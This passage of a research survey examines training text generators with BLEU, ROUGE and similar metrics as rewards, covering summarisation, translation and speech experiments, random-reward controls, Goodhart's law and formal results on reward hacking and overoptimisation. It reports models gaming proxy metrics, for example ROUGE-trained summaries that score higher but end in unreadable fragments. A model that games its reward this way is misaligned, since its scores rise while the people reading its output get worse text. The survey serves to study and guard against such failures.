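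Another model used a reward that combined CIDEr with SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relationships in two captions. It beat the first trained model by a further four percentage points but scored lower on every standard metric. Those metrics had helped produce a better captioner, but they ranked the two trained models in the wrong order.

Captioning may suit n-gram rewards unusually well. Each image in the dataset had at least five human captions, so good wording had more chances to match, and the starting model had plenty of room for improvement. Training only on BLEU raised that score from 0.294 to 0.346 but slightly lowered METEOR, from 0.251 to 0.249. Raters did not see captions from that model, so the experiment does not show how training on BLEU alone affected human judgement.

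### Summaries that scored well and read badly

The first clear case of harm came from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher of Salesforce trained a model on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, first on likelihood and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model produced one summary by random sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. The second summary's score was the baseline, so the model learned from the sampled summary only if the two scores differed.

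A third version of the model mixed the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged summaries of 100 articles. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts), without knowing where it came from.

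| Training | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but lowered readability by 2.6. Careless rating is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. The mixed model's advantage over likelihood training is less certain, since a difference of 0.28 readability points on 100 articles could be due to chance.

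Summaries of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button show that a summary can score well and still read badly. The one from the reward-only model begins with a sentence copied almost exactly from the article but ends with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", followed by single words and stray full stops. Its ROUGE-1 score (the version for single words) was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. The mixed model's summary reads much better but calls Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support.

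Likelihood helped a lot despite its tiny weight of 0.0016. If a sampled summary beats the baseline by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, the reward moves the model towards that summary's words with a weight of about 0.05, some 30 times as large. But the reward pushes in different directions from one sample to the next, while likelihood training always pushes towards text that a person wrote. The small push from likelihood probably adds up over many updates, particularly where changes in how the text reads don't affect its ROUGE score. Google's objective also included likelihood, with a relative weight about ten times as large, which may have protected its translations from similar damage.

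Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. A recall reward would explain the length, since extra words can never lower recall. However, Paulus and colleagues report their results as F1 and do not say which version they used as the reward, so the cause is uncertain.

### Later summarisation experiments

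Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) and found an even larger loss. They had three English speakers rate summaries of 50 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
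| After training with a ROUGE-L reward | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Human reference | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The drops in readability and relevance were statistically significant at the 0.1% level. The effect was large enough to detect with fifty articles. Scialom and colleagues found that the summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless as they got longer.

This result also suggests that mixing in likelihood doesn't always protect readability. Scialom and colleagues say that all their reinforcement learning runs used a mixed objective, but they don't give the weight for the ROUGE run. If they used the Salesforce team's weight of 0.9984, the same mixture kept one model readable but not the other. The right balance may depend on the model and on how long training continues.

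Checking ROUGE-2 as a second metric would have given a warning in the 2019 experiment, where it fell by 1.5 points, but not for the Salesforce model, whose outputs were unreadable even though ROUGE-2 rose by 0.9. Two n-gram scores can share the same weakness, so a rise in both is not a substitute for reading the outputs.

Scialom and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings from the Salesforce experiment, which covered summaries from all three kinds of training. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance, and ROUGE-2 had 0.12 and 0.18. Both metrics therefore agreed very weakly with human ratings of individual summaries, in a sample that included output from models trained to score well. The readability and relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.77. An unreadable summary conveys little, so raters may have marked down its relevance partly because of how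 it was written. The relevance ratings therefore don't independently measure whether ROUGE training selected better facts.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, took the warning about readability seriously and mixed likelihood into every reinforcement learning run. Like the Salesforce team, they preferred ROUGE-L as a reward because it improved the metrics overall more than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. The ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-2 from 17.33 to 17.72 and ROUGE-L from 36.07 to 36.66, much smaller gains than in the experiments that damaged readability.

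Raters preferred one of the paper's models to an earlier system, by 55 to 34 on relevance and 54 to 33 on readability over 100 samples. But that model was trained with rewards that gave extra weight to important words and measured whether the summary followed logically from the reference. The raters did not compare it with the model trained on plain ROUGE, so their preference is only weak evidence about ROUGE as a reward.

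### Later translation experiments

Translation experiments that followed Google's mostly produced small gains in BLEU and mixed human ratings. In *Beyond BLEU* (2019), minimum risk training with smoothed BLEU raised BLEU scores by 0.05 to 0.63 points for four languages. Human ratings of 200 sentences per language were flat or slightly lower for three of the four.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, obtained a somewhat better result with smoothed BLEU. Their method generates ten candidates for each source sentence and finds the ones with the highest and lowest rewards, $y^+$ and $y^-$. Training then minimises

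$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha\left(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\right) - s_\theta(y^+) + s_\theta(y^-)\right),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the model's own score for a translation. The loss reaches zero once the model prefers the better candidate by a margin proportional to the difference in reward. The other eight candidates have no effect on the update.

Paid raters compared translations from the models before and after BLEU training, on 50 sentences for each of three languages. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they judged the BLEU-trained model's translation better or worse. The rest were ties.

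| Into English from | BLEU before and after | Meaning: better / worse | Fluency: better / worse | Completeness: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 30.98 | 29% / 7% | 23% / 7% | 23% / 9% |
| Russian | 34.20 → 35.11 | 31% / 21% | 23% / 26% | 26% / 26% |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 28.92 | 18% / 21% | 18% / 18% | 16% / 13% |

German improved on all three measures, Russian improved only on meaning, and Japanese hardly changed. Across all three languages, the BLEU-trained model was better on meaning for 26% of sentences and worse for 16%. With about 150 sentences, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large around 8% of the time. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it shows that BLEU training need not make translations worse.

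The raters were also less independent of the metric than Google's. Shu and colleagues could not find enough workers who knew the source languages, so they asked raters to judge the translations against the reference and made checking the source optional. A rater who looks for similarity to the reference may favour some of the same translations as BLEU. But the raters in *Beyond BLEU* also scored translations by how well they conveyed the reference's information, and they saw no general improvement, so judging this way does not guarantee a good result for BLEU.

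In both studies, BLEU training made only limited use of the candidates. Shu and colleagues found that it changed an average of 3.4 tokens per sentence, in sentences of about 25 words. Their training curves were also less stable with BLEU than with a learned metric. Beam search often produces candidates that differ only in words that don't match the reference, so BLEU gives them equal scores and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Beyond BLEU* also found that BLEU separated candidates less finely than a measure of similarity in meaning did.

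The 2015 experiment with the large gain is the only one of these translation experiments in which BLEU rose by more than a point and people compared the results. It also found the clearest preference for the trained model. A plausible reason is that a weak model makes many errors that both readers and BLEU can detect, such as missing phrases, whereas further gains for a good model depend more on matching the reference's choice of words. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and tests with uninformative rewards raise doubts about how much of such gains comes from the metric.

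### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards for speech models

The choice of n-gram metric came up again in 2025, for models that take speech as input and write text. In *ADVANCING SPEECH UNDERSTANDING IN SPEECH-AWARE LANGUAGE MODELS WITH GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained IBM's Granite Speech 2B model to answer questions about audiobook passages. They compared five rewards under GRPO, usually with eight answers per question, and used supervised fine-tuning, which maximizes the likelihood of the reference answers, as a baseline.

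| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.88 | 49.07 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 37.82 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

The pattern resembles the one for headlines ten years earlier. Training on BLEU gave a ROUGE-2 score within a point of the one from training on ROUGE-2, but training on ROUGE-2 gave a BLEU score 7 points lower than training on BLEU. All three ROUGE rewards also gave lower BLEU and METEOR scores than supervised fine-tuning.

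The cause here may be that the answers had become too short, since METEOR gives recall more weight than precision and its values were low after ROUGE training. Ranzato's headlines, by contrast, had probably become too long under a recall reward. This is only a guess, because Elmakies and colleagues do not report the length of the answers or which version of ROUGE they used.

They kept training stable with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Without the penalty, training broke down, especially on larger datasets, but a stronger penalty limited the gain in reward. Like the likelihood term in the older experiments, the penalty discourages the model from raising its score by writing very differently than it did before.

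They also tried adding the reference to each group of answers, as the 2015 minimum-risk experiment had done. This raised BLEU for speech translation but lowered it for question answering. The base model had already learned to translate speech but had never trained on spoken questions, which may explain why the reference was harder to learn from for question answering.

Elmakies and colleagues chose BLEU as their reward because it had the best average over six automatic scores. Three of the six were ROUGE scores, so the average did not obviously favour BLEU. But no human raters read the answers, and a language model had written the references for the question-answering task. A higher score on that task means that an answer is closer to that model's wording, not necessarily that people would find it more useful.

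## Experiments with uninformative rewards

Training a model with BLEU as the reward can raise its BLEU score for reasons unrelated to the information in the reward. Training also gives the model practice on its own text and makes it more confident, and either change could raise the score. To test for this, researchers can train a second copy in the same way but give every output the same reward, or a random one. If this copy improves just as much, the gain did not depend on using BLEU as the reward.

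### The peakiness effect

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran this control in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They were concerned that REINFORCE learns only from words that the model samples, while a pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each step. Researchers typically draw 1 to 20 samples per context (the source sentence plus the translation so far) and train for 1 to 100 epochs, so the model seldom samples any other words. Without a baseline, even a mediocre word that is already probable becomes more probable when the model samples it. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability the peakiness effect.

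It can occur even if every word earns a reward of 1. Suppose a simple model has an adjustable score $\theta_j$ for each word $j$ and converts these scores into probabilities $p_j$. After sampling a word $y$, REINFORCE changes the scores by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \eta\,\left(\mathbf{1}[y=j] - p_j\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=j]$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. If the favourite has a probability of 0.9, nine draws in ten raise its score by $0.1\eta$ and the tenth lowers it by $0.9\eta$. The average change is zero, but a single update is nine times as likely to raise the favourite's score as to lower it. Training seldom returns to the same context more than a few times, so in many contexts the favourite's score only goes up.

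Choshen and colleagues simulated choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. With a constant reward, a single update usually increased the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Average entropy, which is lower when probability is more concentrated, fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

They also tried an informative reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest and 0 for everything else. The correct token became the first choice within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run. The noise-free reward and a learning rate about 1,000 times the normal one made learning easier than usual in some ways. But rewarding the ten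 initially top-ranked tokens would itself encourage some concentration of probability on them.

### A constant reward in translation

In a full German-to-English system, Choshen and colleagues rewarded each word with the average BLEU of 20 sampled ways of completing the sentence. This raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward of 1 raised it almost as much, to 30.72.

BLEU training also reduced average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. More correct tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change among the other top ranks. The constant reward produced a similar pattern. When the starting model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. According to the simulation, training was unlikely to promote those tokens.

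Greater confidence alone can't explain why the correct token ranked first more often, because sharpening a distribution doesn't change the order of its tokens. The ranking may have changed because the model uses the same parameters in every context, so reinforcing a correct token in one context can change which token ranks first in another, where the top candidates are close. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the rise in confidence during reinforcement learning to similarities between a model's internal representations.

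Choshen and colleagues had another reason to doubt that BLEU was responsible for the earlier gain. When they subtracted a constant from the reward so that it averaged zero, the model stopped learning. Centring the reward normally speeds up REINFORCE, so the gain may have depended on the rewards being positive.

### A flaw in minimum risk training

Minimum risk training produced the large gain in BLEU and human preference in the 2015 experiment. Choshen and colleagues call its usual form contrastive, because it increases the weight of one sampled output at the expense of others in the same sample. They proved that this form does not, in general, maximise the expected reward.

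Their counterexample has three possible outputs, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. One adjustable number sets their probabilities. Increasing it makes the best and worst outputs more likely and the middle one less likely. The expected reward is highest when the number is 0.25, but contrastive training with samples of two outputs settles at about 0.295.

The error arises because an output's probability counts twice, first when the model draws the sample and again when training weights the outputs in it. Training therefore gives too little weight to comparisons between a likely output and an unlikely one. In the example, this understates how much worse it is to produce the worst output than the middle one.

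The proof shows that the method can miss its target, but it doesn't show how large the miss is in practice. In the example, the expected reward is 0.5605, and the best possible is 0.5625. The 2015 experiment also used a very small exponent. As the exponent approaches zero, the result in the example approaches the correct 0.25, although the updates become very small. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that the 2015 gains were unrelated to BLEU.

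### The reply from domain adaptation

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the model in the first experiment had too little left to learn, because its reinforcement learning used the same data as its pretraining. They therefore compared two German-to-English models trained with BLEU rewards on the IWSLT14 dataset. One had been pretrained on IWSLT14 and the other on WMT15, a larger dataset from a different domain.

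The table shows BLEU on IWSLT14 test data. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely token rose in the model from the other domain.

| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
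| BLEU rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised training on references | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, the information in BLEU mattered. The constant reward made the model more confident than any other reward did, but it did not improve the translations. BLEU fell during that training, so the unchanged score of 20.35 probably means that Kiegeland and Kreutzer kept the starting model. A lower learning rate prevented the decline but raised BLEU by only 0.09 points. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.12, while the BLEU rewards raised it by 0.08 to 0.13.

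Rescaling the reward added almost a point of BLEU without making the model more confident than the plain reward did. Like a baseline, rescaling lets training push the model away from poor translations. Subtracting the running average helped even more. Minimum risk training did best, but it also used five samples per sentence instead of one, so its lead can't be due to scaling alone.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked tokens can move up. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen, moved more correct tokens out of the lowest rank they tracked. Subtracting the average reward also helped. But the translations did not always improve. In the same-domain test, a temperature of 1.2 gave a BLEU score of 34.15, slightly below the 34.24 at the normal temperature.

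The same-domain results partly support the earlier criticism, since no method gained more than about half a point. However, the constant reward did not reproduce the 0.41-point gain that Choshen and colleagues found, and the reason is unclear. *RL in NMT*, a personal blog post on Heidelberg University's website, had already noted that large gains from reinforcement learning tended to appear under domain shift. There, the reward contains information the model has not yet learned.

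### Making the reward easier to learn from

The group that had raised the doubts followed up by testing whether the large vocabulary was the obstacle, since a model with fewer tokens to choose from can try a larger share of them (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*). They trained models to translate four languages into English, using minimum risk training with a BLEU reward and some likelihood training.

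With a normal target vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, this added 0.17 to 0.60 points of BLEU. With 1,000 tokens, it added 0.83 to 1.59 points, and more of the correct tokens moved up from low ranks. The small-vocabulary models still scored lower because they started from lower scores.

Yehudai and colleagues also kept a large vocabulary but took its word representations from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, and held them fixed. Similar words then have similar representations, so the model can apply what it learns about one word to similar words. This method scored about 1.5 points higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning. Two professional translators also rated 100 sentences per language and scored its output higher in all four languages.

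That preference is not clear evidence for BLEU as a reward, because the BERT representations had improved the model before reinforcement learning. For German, they raised BLEU from 22.38 to 23.46, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.71. The translators compared the final model with one trained with reinforcement learning but without BERT, so their ratings combine both improvements.

### How this affects the human evaluations

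If training on a metric barely changes what a model writes, unchanged human ratings are only weak evidence that the metric is a poor proxy for human judgement. Google's raters saw no improvement after a 0.81-point gain in BLEU, but they may have been comparing two very similar systems. If so, their ratings are little help in predicting how readers would judge a model that had fully learned to score well on GLEU.

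A constant reward could not have produced Google's gain, because the team subtracted the average reward over samples, which would have cancelled a constant reward out. GLEU probably influenced the training. But the model had already learned from the same kind of data, so the reward may have affected only a few choices between words with similar probabilities.

BLEU can also be almost uninformative for some tasks. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) examined BLEU as a reward for individual steps and found that most of the values were near zero. A model that fails to improve under such a reward may have received too few useful signals.

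Human preference for a BLEU-trained model is weak evidence that BLEU is a useful reward if a constant or random reward might have produced the same improvement. The 2015 minimum-risk experiment did not test such a reward as a control, and its candidates always included the reference translation.

Human ratings are more informative when the choice of reward clearly changes the output. In Elmakies and colleagues' speech experiments, for example, replacing BLEU with ROUGE-2 as the reward lowered the BLEU score by 7 points. For the same reason, the summarisation experiments in which ROUGE-L rose sharply and readability collapsed are stronger evidence about the metric than Google's null result.

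### Random rewards and large pretrained models

Researchers later returned to the question with large language models, mostly in mathematics. Equal rewards also cancel out under GRPO, so a constant reward can't serve as a control. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore assigned rewards of 0 or 1 at random.

Training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

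Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. They argue that clipping therefore favours habits the model already has.

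Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and random rewards often improved the Qwen model without clipping. Clipping made the model more confident, but confidence alone did not improve accuracy. They found that stronger models, including a version of Llama, were more likely to benefit from random rewards.

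Memorised test problems may also play a part. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the Qwen model could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They tested versions of one OLMo model saved at successive points in its original training. At the end of general pretraining, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 79.5. After a little more training on selected, task-focused data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though most of that gain came from four of the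 eight runs. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

When Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same texts with the same random rewards, the later version still improved more. The effect of an uninformative reward therefore depends on the starting model, and a control run on one model may not be valid for another. The results also varied so much between runs that the result of a single control run could easily be misleading.

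In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) conclude that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. The translation simulations led to a similar conclusion. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that a strong starting model also makes noisy updates less of a problem, so plain REINFORCE can work well.

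These mathematics experiments show that a large gain on a benchmark need not come from the information in the reward, though none of them used BLEU. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as a routine control and testing several model families. Chang and colleagues included a random-reward control when they trained chat models with BLEU as the reward.

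## What happens as a proxy is optimised harder

A reward that is informative about quality can still make texts worse if training optimises it too hard. Whether this happens depends mostly on how good the few texts that the metric scores highest are, and those texts have very little effect on an ordinary correlation.

### A model in which more selection always helps

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N, in which a model writes N texts and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the proxy $P$ and human-judged quality $Q$ both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the model's texts, and that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Texts with a proxy score of $p$ then have an average quality of $rp$. If $m_N$ is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the text that best-of-N keeps has

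$$\mathbb{E}[P] = m_N, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = r\,m_N.$$

For $r = 0.3$ this gives the following values, in standard deviations. The last column is the KL divergence from the starting model, which is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-N.

| N | Proxy | Quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 8.21 |

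In this model, a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 puts about 60% of pairs in the right order, which is close to BLEU's accuracy on single sentences. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 texts with such a proxy still improves quality by 0.75 standard deviations on average, but the proxy score rises by 2.51 standard deviations, and about 22% of the chosen texts are worse than the average text before selection.

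Quality grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both when picking from samples and when training shifts the whole distribution. In the second case, the smallest KL divergence that raises the proxy's mean by $s$ standard deviations is $s^2/2$, so quality rises by $r\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$.

More selection here brings diminishing benefits but never does harm, and a worse metric only slows progress. This does not fully explain the summarisation experiments in which ROUGE rose and readability collapsed.

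### When the highest scores mislead

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N without assuming normal distributions. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of texts at proxy quantile $u$, so that $q(0.99)$ describes texts that outscore 99% of what the model writes. The expected quality of the chosen text is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

As N grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top of the range. At N = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of texts. $V$ rises with N if $q$ rises across the whole range, and can fall only if $q$ decreases somewhere.

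Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals the proxy quantile, except that the top 1% of texts by proxy score are gibberish with a quality of 0. The integral becomes $\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.99^{N+1}$.

| N | Average quality of the chosen text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.05 |

In this example, the correlation between proxy quantile and quality is 0.94, far higher than any n-gram metric achieves on single texts. Yet the text the proxy ranks highest out of 100 is worse than one picked at random, whereas in the normal model a correlation of 0.3 was safe at every N. Ordinary checks could easily miss the flaw, because a random sample of 50 texts would contain no gibberish about 60% of the time.

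Gui and colleagues also analyse the case where the proxy equals quality plus an independent error and quality has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, the chosen text's quality approaches that limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, which take extreme values more often, quality levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values more often still, quality eventually returns to the average of unselected texts, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extreme error.

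The simulations used up to 512 candidates. With very heavy tails, quality rose and then fell at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. With milder tails, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are larger for bad texts than for good ones. A very high score then tends to come from a bad text with a large error, so selecting strongly for high scores can produce worse texts than choosing at random. In one simulation where quality fell, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

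Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 responses per prompt, and the only clear failures were in code generation. But 32 responses show little about the top 0.1% of texts, which reinforcement learning may reach.

### Goodhart's law

The general idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them.

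Regressional Goodhart is the only form of Goodhart's law that occurs in the normal model. A high score is partly quality and partly luck, so selecting on the score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to correct because the score can be discounted in advance. With a correlation of 0.3, expected quality rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the proxy. The discount makes the forecast accurate, but it doesn't change which text scores highest unless the errors are larger for some texts than for others.

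Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the proxy was related to quality, as with the gibberish in the top 1%. The fragments at the end of ROUGE-trained summaries fit this description, because ordinary summaries rarely contain them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown, in which optimisation destroys a correlation that held for the starting model and makes the model worse than it was at the start.

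In causal Goodhart, the proxy and quality are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the proxy doesn't raise quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. ROUGE recall has this weakness, since padding a text can raise its score.

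Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately manipulates the proxy, and the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were too weak to do that. Reinforcement learning can exploit a metric without intent, because it only has to make high-scoring texts more likely.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes instead of causes. In the weak form of the law, optimising the measure further does not help the true goal, and in the strong form it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

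### What theorems rule out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change to the model's behaviour raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. They show that it is unrealistic to expect a proxy to be unhackable.

A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every text correctly. Suppose three texts have qualities of 0, 2 and 3, and a metric scores them 0, 1 and 3. A model that always writes the middle text has a quality of 2 and a score of 1. If it switches to writing the worst and best texts half the time each, its average score rises to 1.5 but its average quality falls to 1.5, because the metric undervalues the middle text.

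Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy can be hacked, meaning that a model can raise it while lowering the true reward, if the model may choose its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are proxies that give every model the same score and those that rank all possible models exactly as the true reward does. A useful unhackable proxy always exists if there are only finitely many models to choose from, but training a language model adjusts its probabilities continuously. The proof covers decision problems with finitely many states and actions.

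The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Under it, a proxy is hackable even if the harm is tiny or training would never find the harmful change. The theorem therefore shows that BLEU and ROUGE have no general guarantee of safety, but not that optimising them will go wrong.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, mixed them to create proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. That share depends on the problems they chose, so it is not an estimate for language models.

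Their explanation is geometric. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Optimising the proxy moves the behaviour in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face towards a higher proxy reward. The true reward may rise during the first stage and fall during the second.

In a toy example, a summary has coverage of important content $x$, which can't exceed 1, and an amount of filler $y$, which has no limit for now. Let the proxy be $x + y$ and quality be $x - y/2$. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally from 0, and at $x = y = 1$ the proxy is 2 and quality is 0.5. After that, only filler can increase. At $y = 2$ the proxy is 3 and quality is back to 0, and at $y = 3$ the proxy is 4 and quality is −0.5. Quality falls, even though neither formula has changed, because the model can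 no longer raise the proxy in ways that also help readers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that keeping the trained model close to the starting model in KL divergence may not help. They treat the proxy as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. Such a model behaves like the starting model nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output whose proxy reward is far above its true quality.

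The KL divergence this requires can be small. Suppose the chance of a proxy score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion texts. Raising their frequency to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the scores followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a KL divergence of 1.5.

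Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this catastrophic failure, so it can't happen with BLEU, GLEU or ROUGE, which never exceed 1. But a bounded metric can still give its highest scores to bad texts, as in the gibberish example.

There is also a theorem that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. For example, if the error is large for middling texts and absent for very good and very bad ones, selecting for extreme scores picks middling texts, and quality returns to the average.

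Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They suspect that when such models do fail, it is usually because their errors depend on output quality, with heavily overrated outputs also tending to be worse. The errors of n-gram metrics probably depend on quality too, since truncated phrases and filler can raise a summary's ROUGE score while making it harder to read.

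### ROUGE under pressure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, provide the most direct evidence about an n-gram metric. They had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models to predict their preferences, and used the predictions as rewards. They then checked how often ROUGE and other scores agreed with the labellers. Their agreement tables list a single score called ROUGE, which may not be ROUGE-2.

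Each pair is two summaries of the same post by the same model, as in a GRPO group. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with a labeller. "Length" means always choosing the longer summary.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Length | Large reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Large supervised model | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
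| Large model trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

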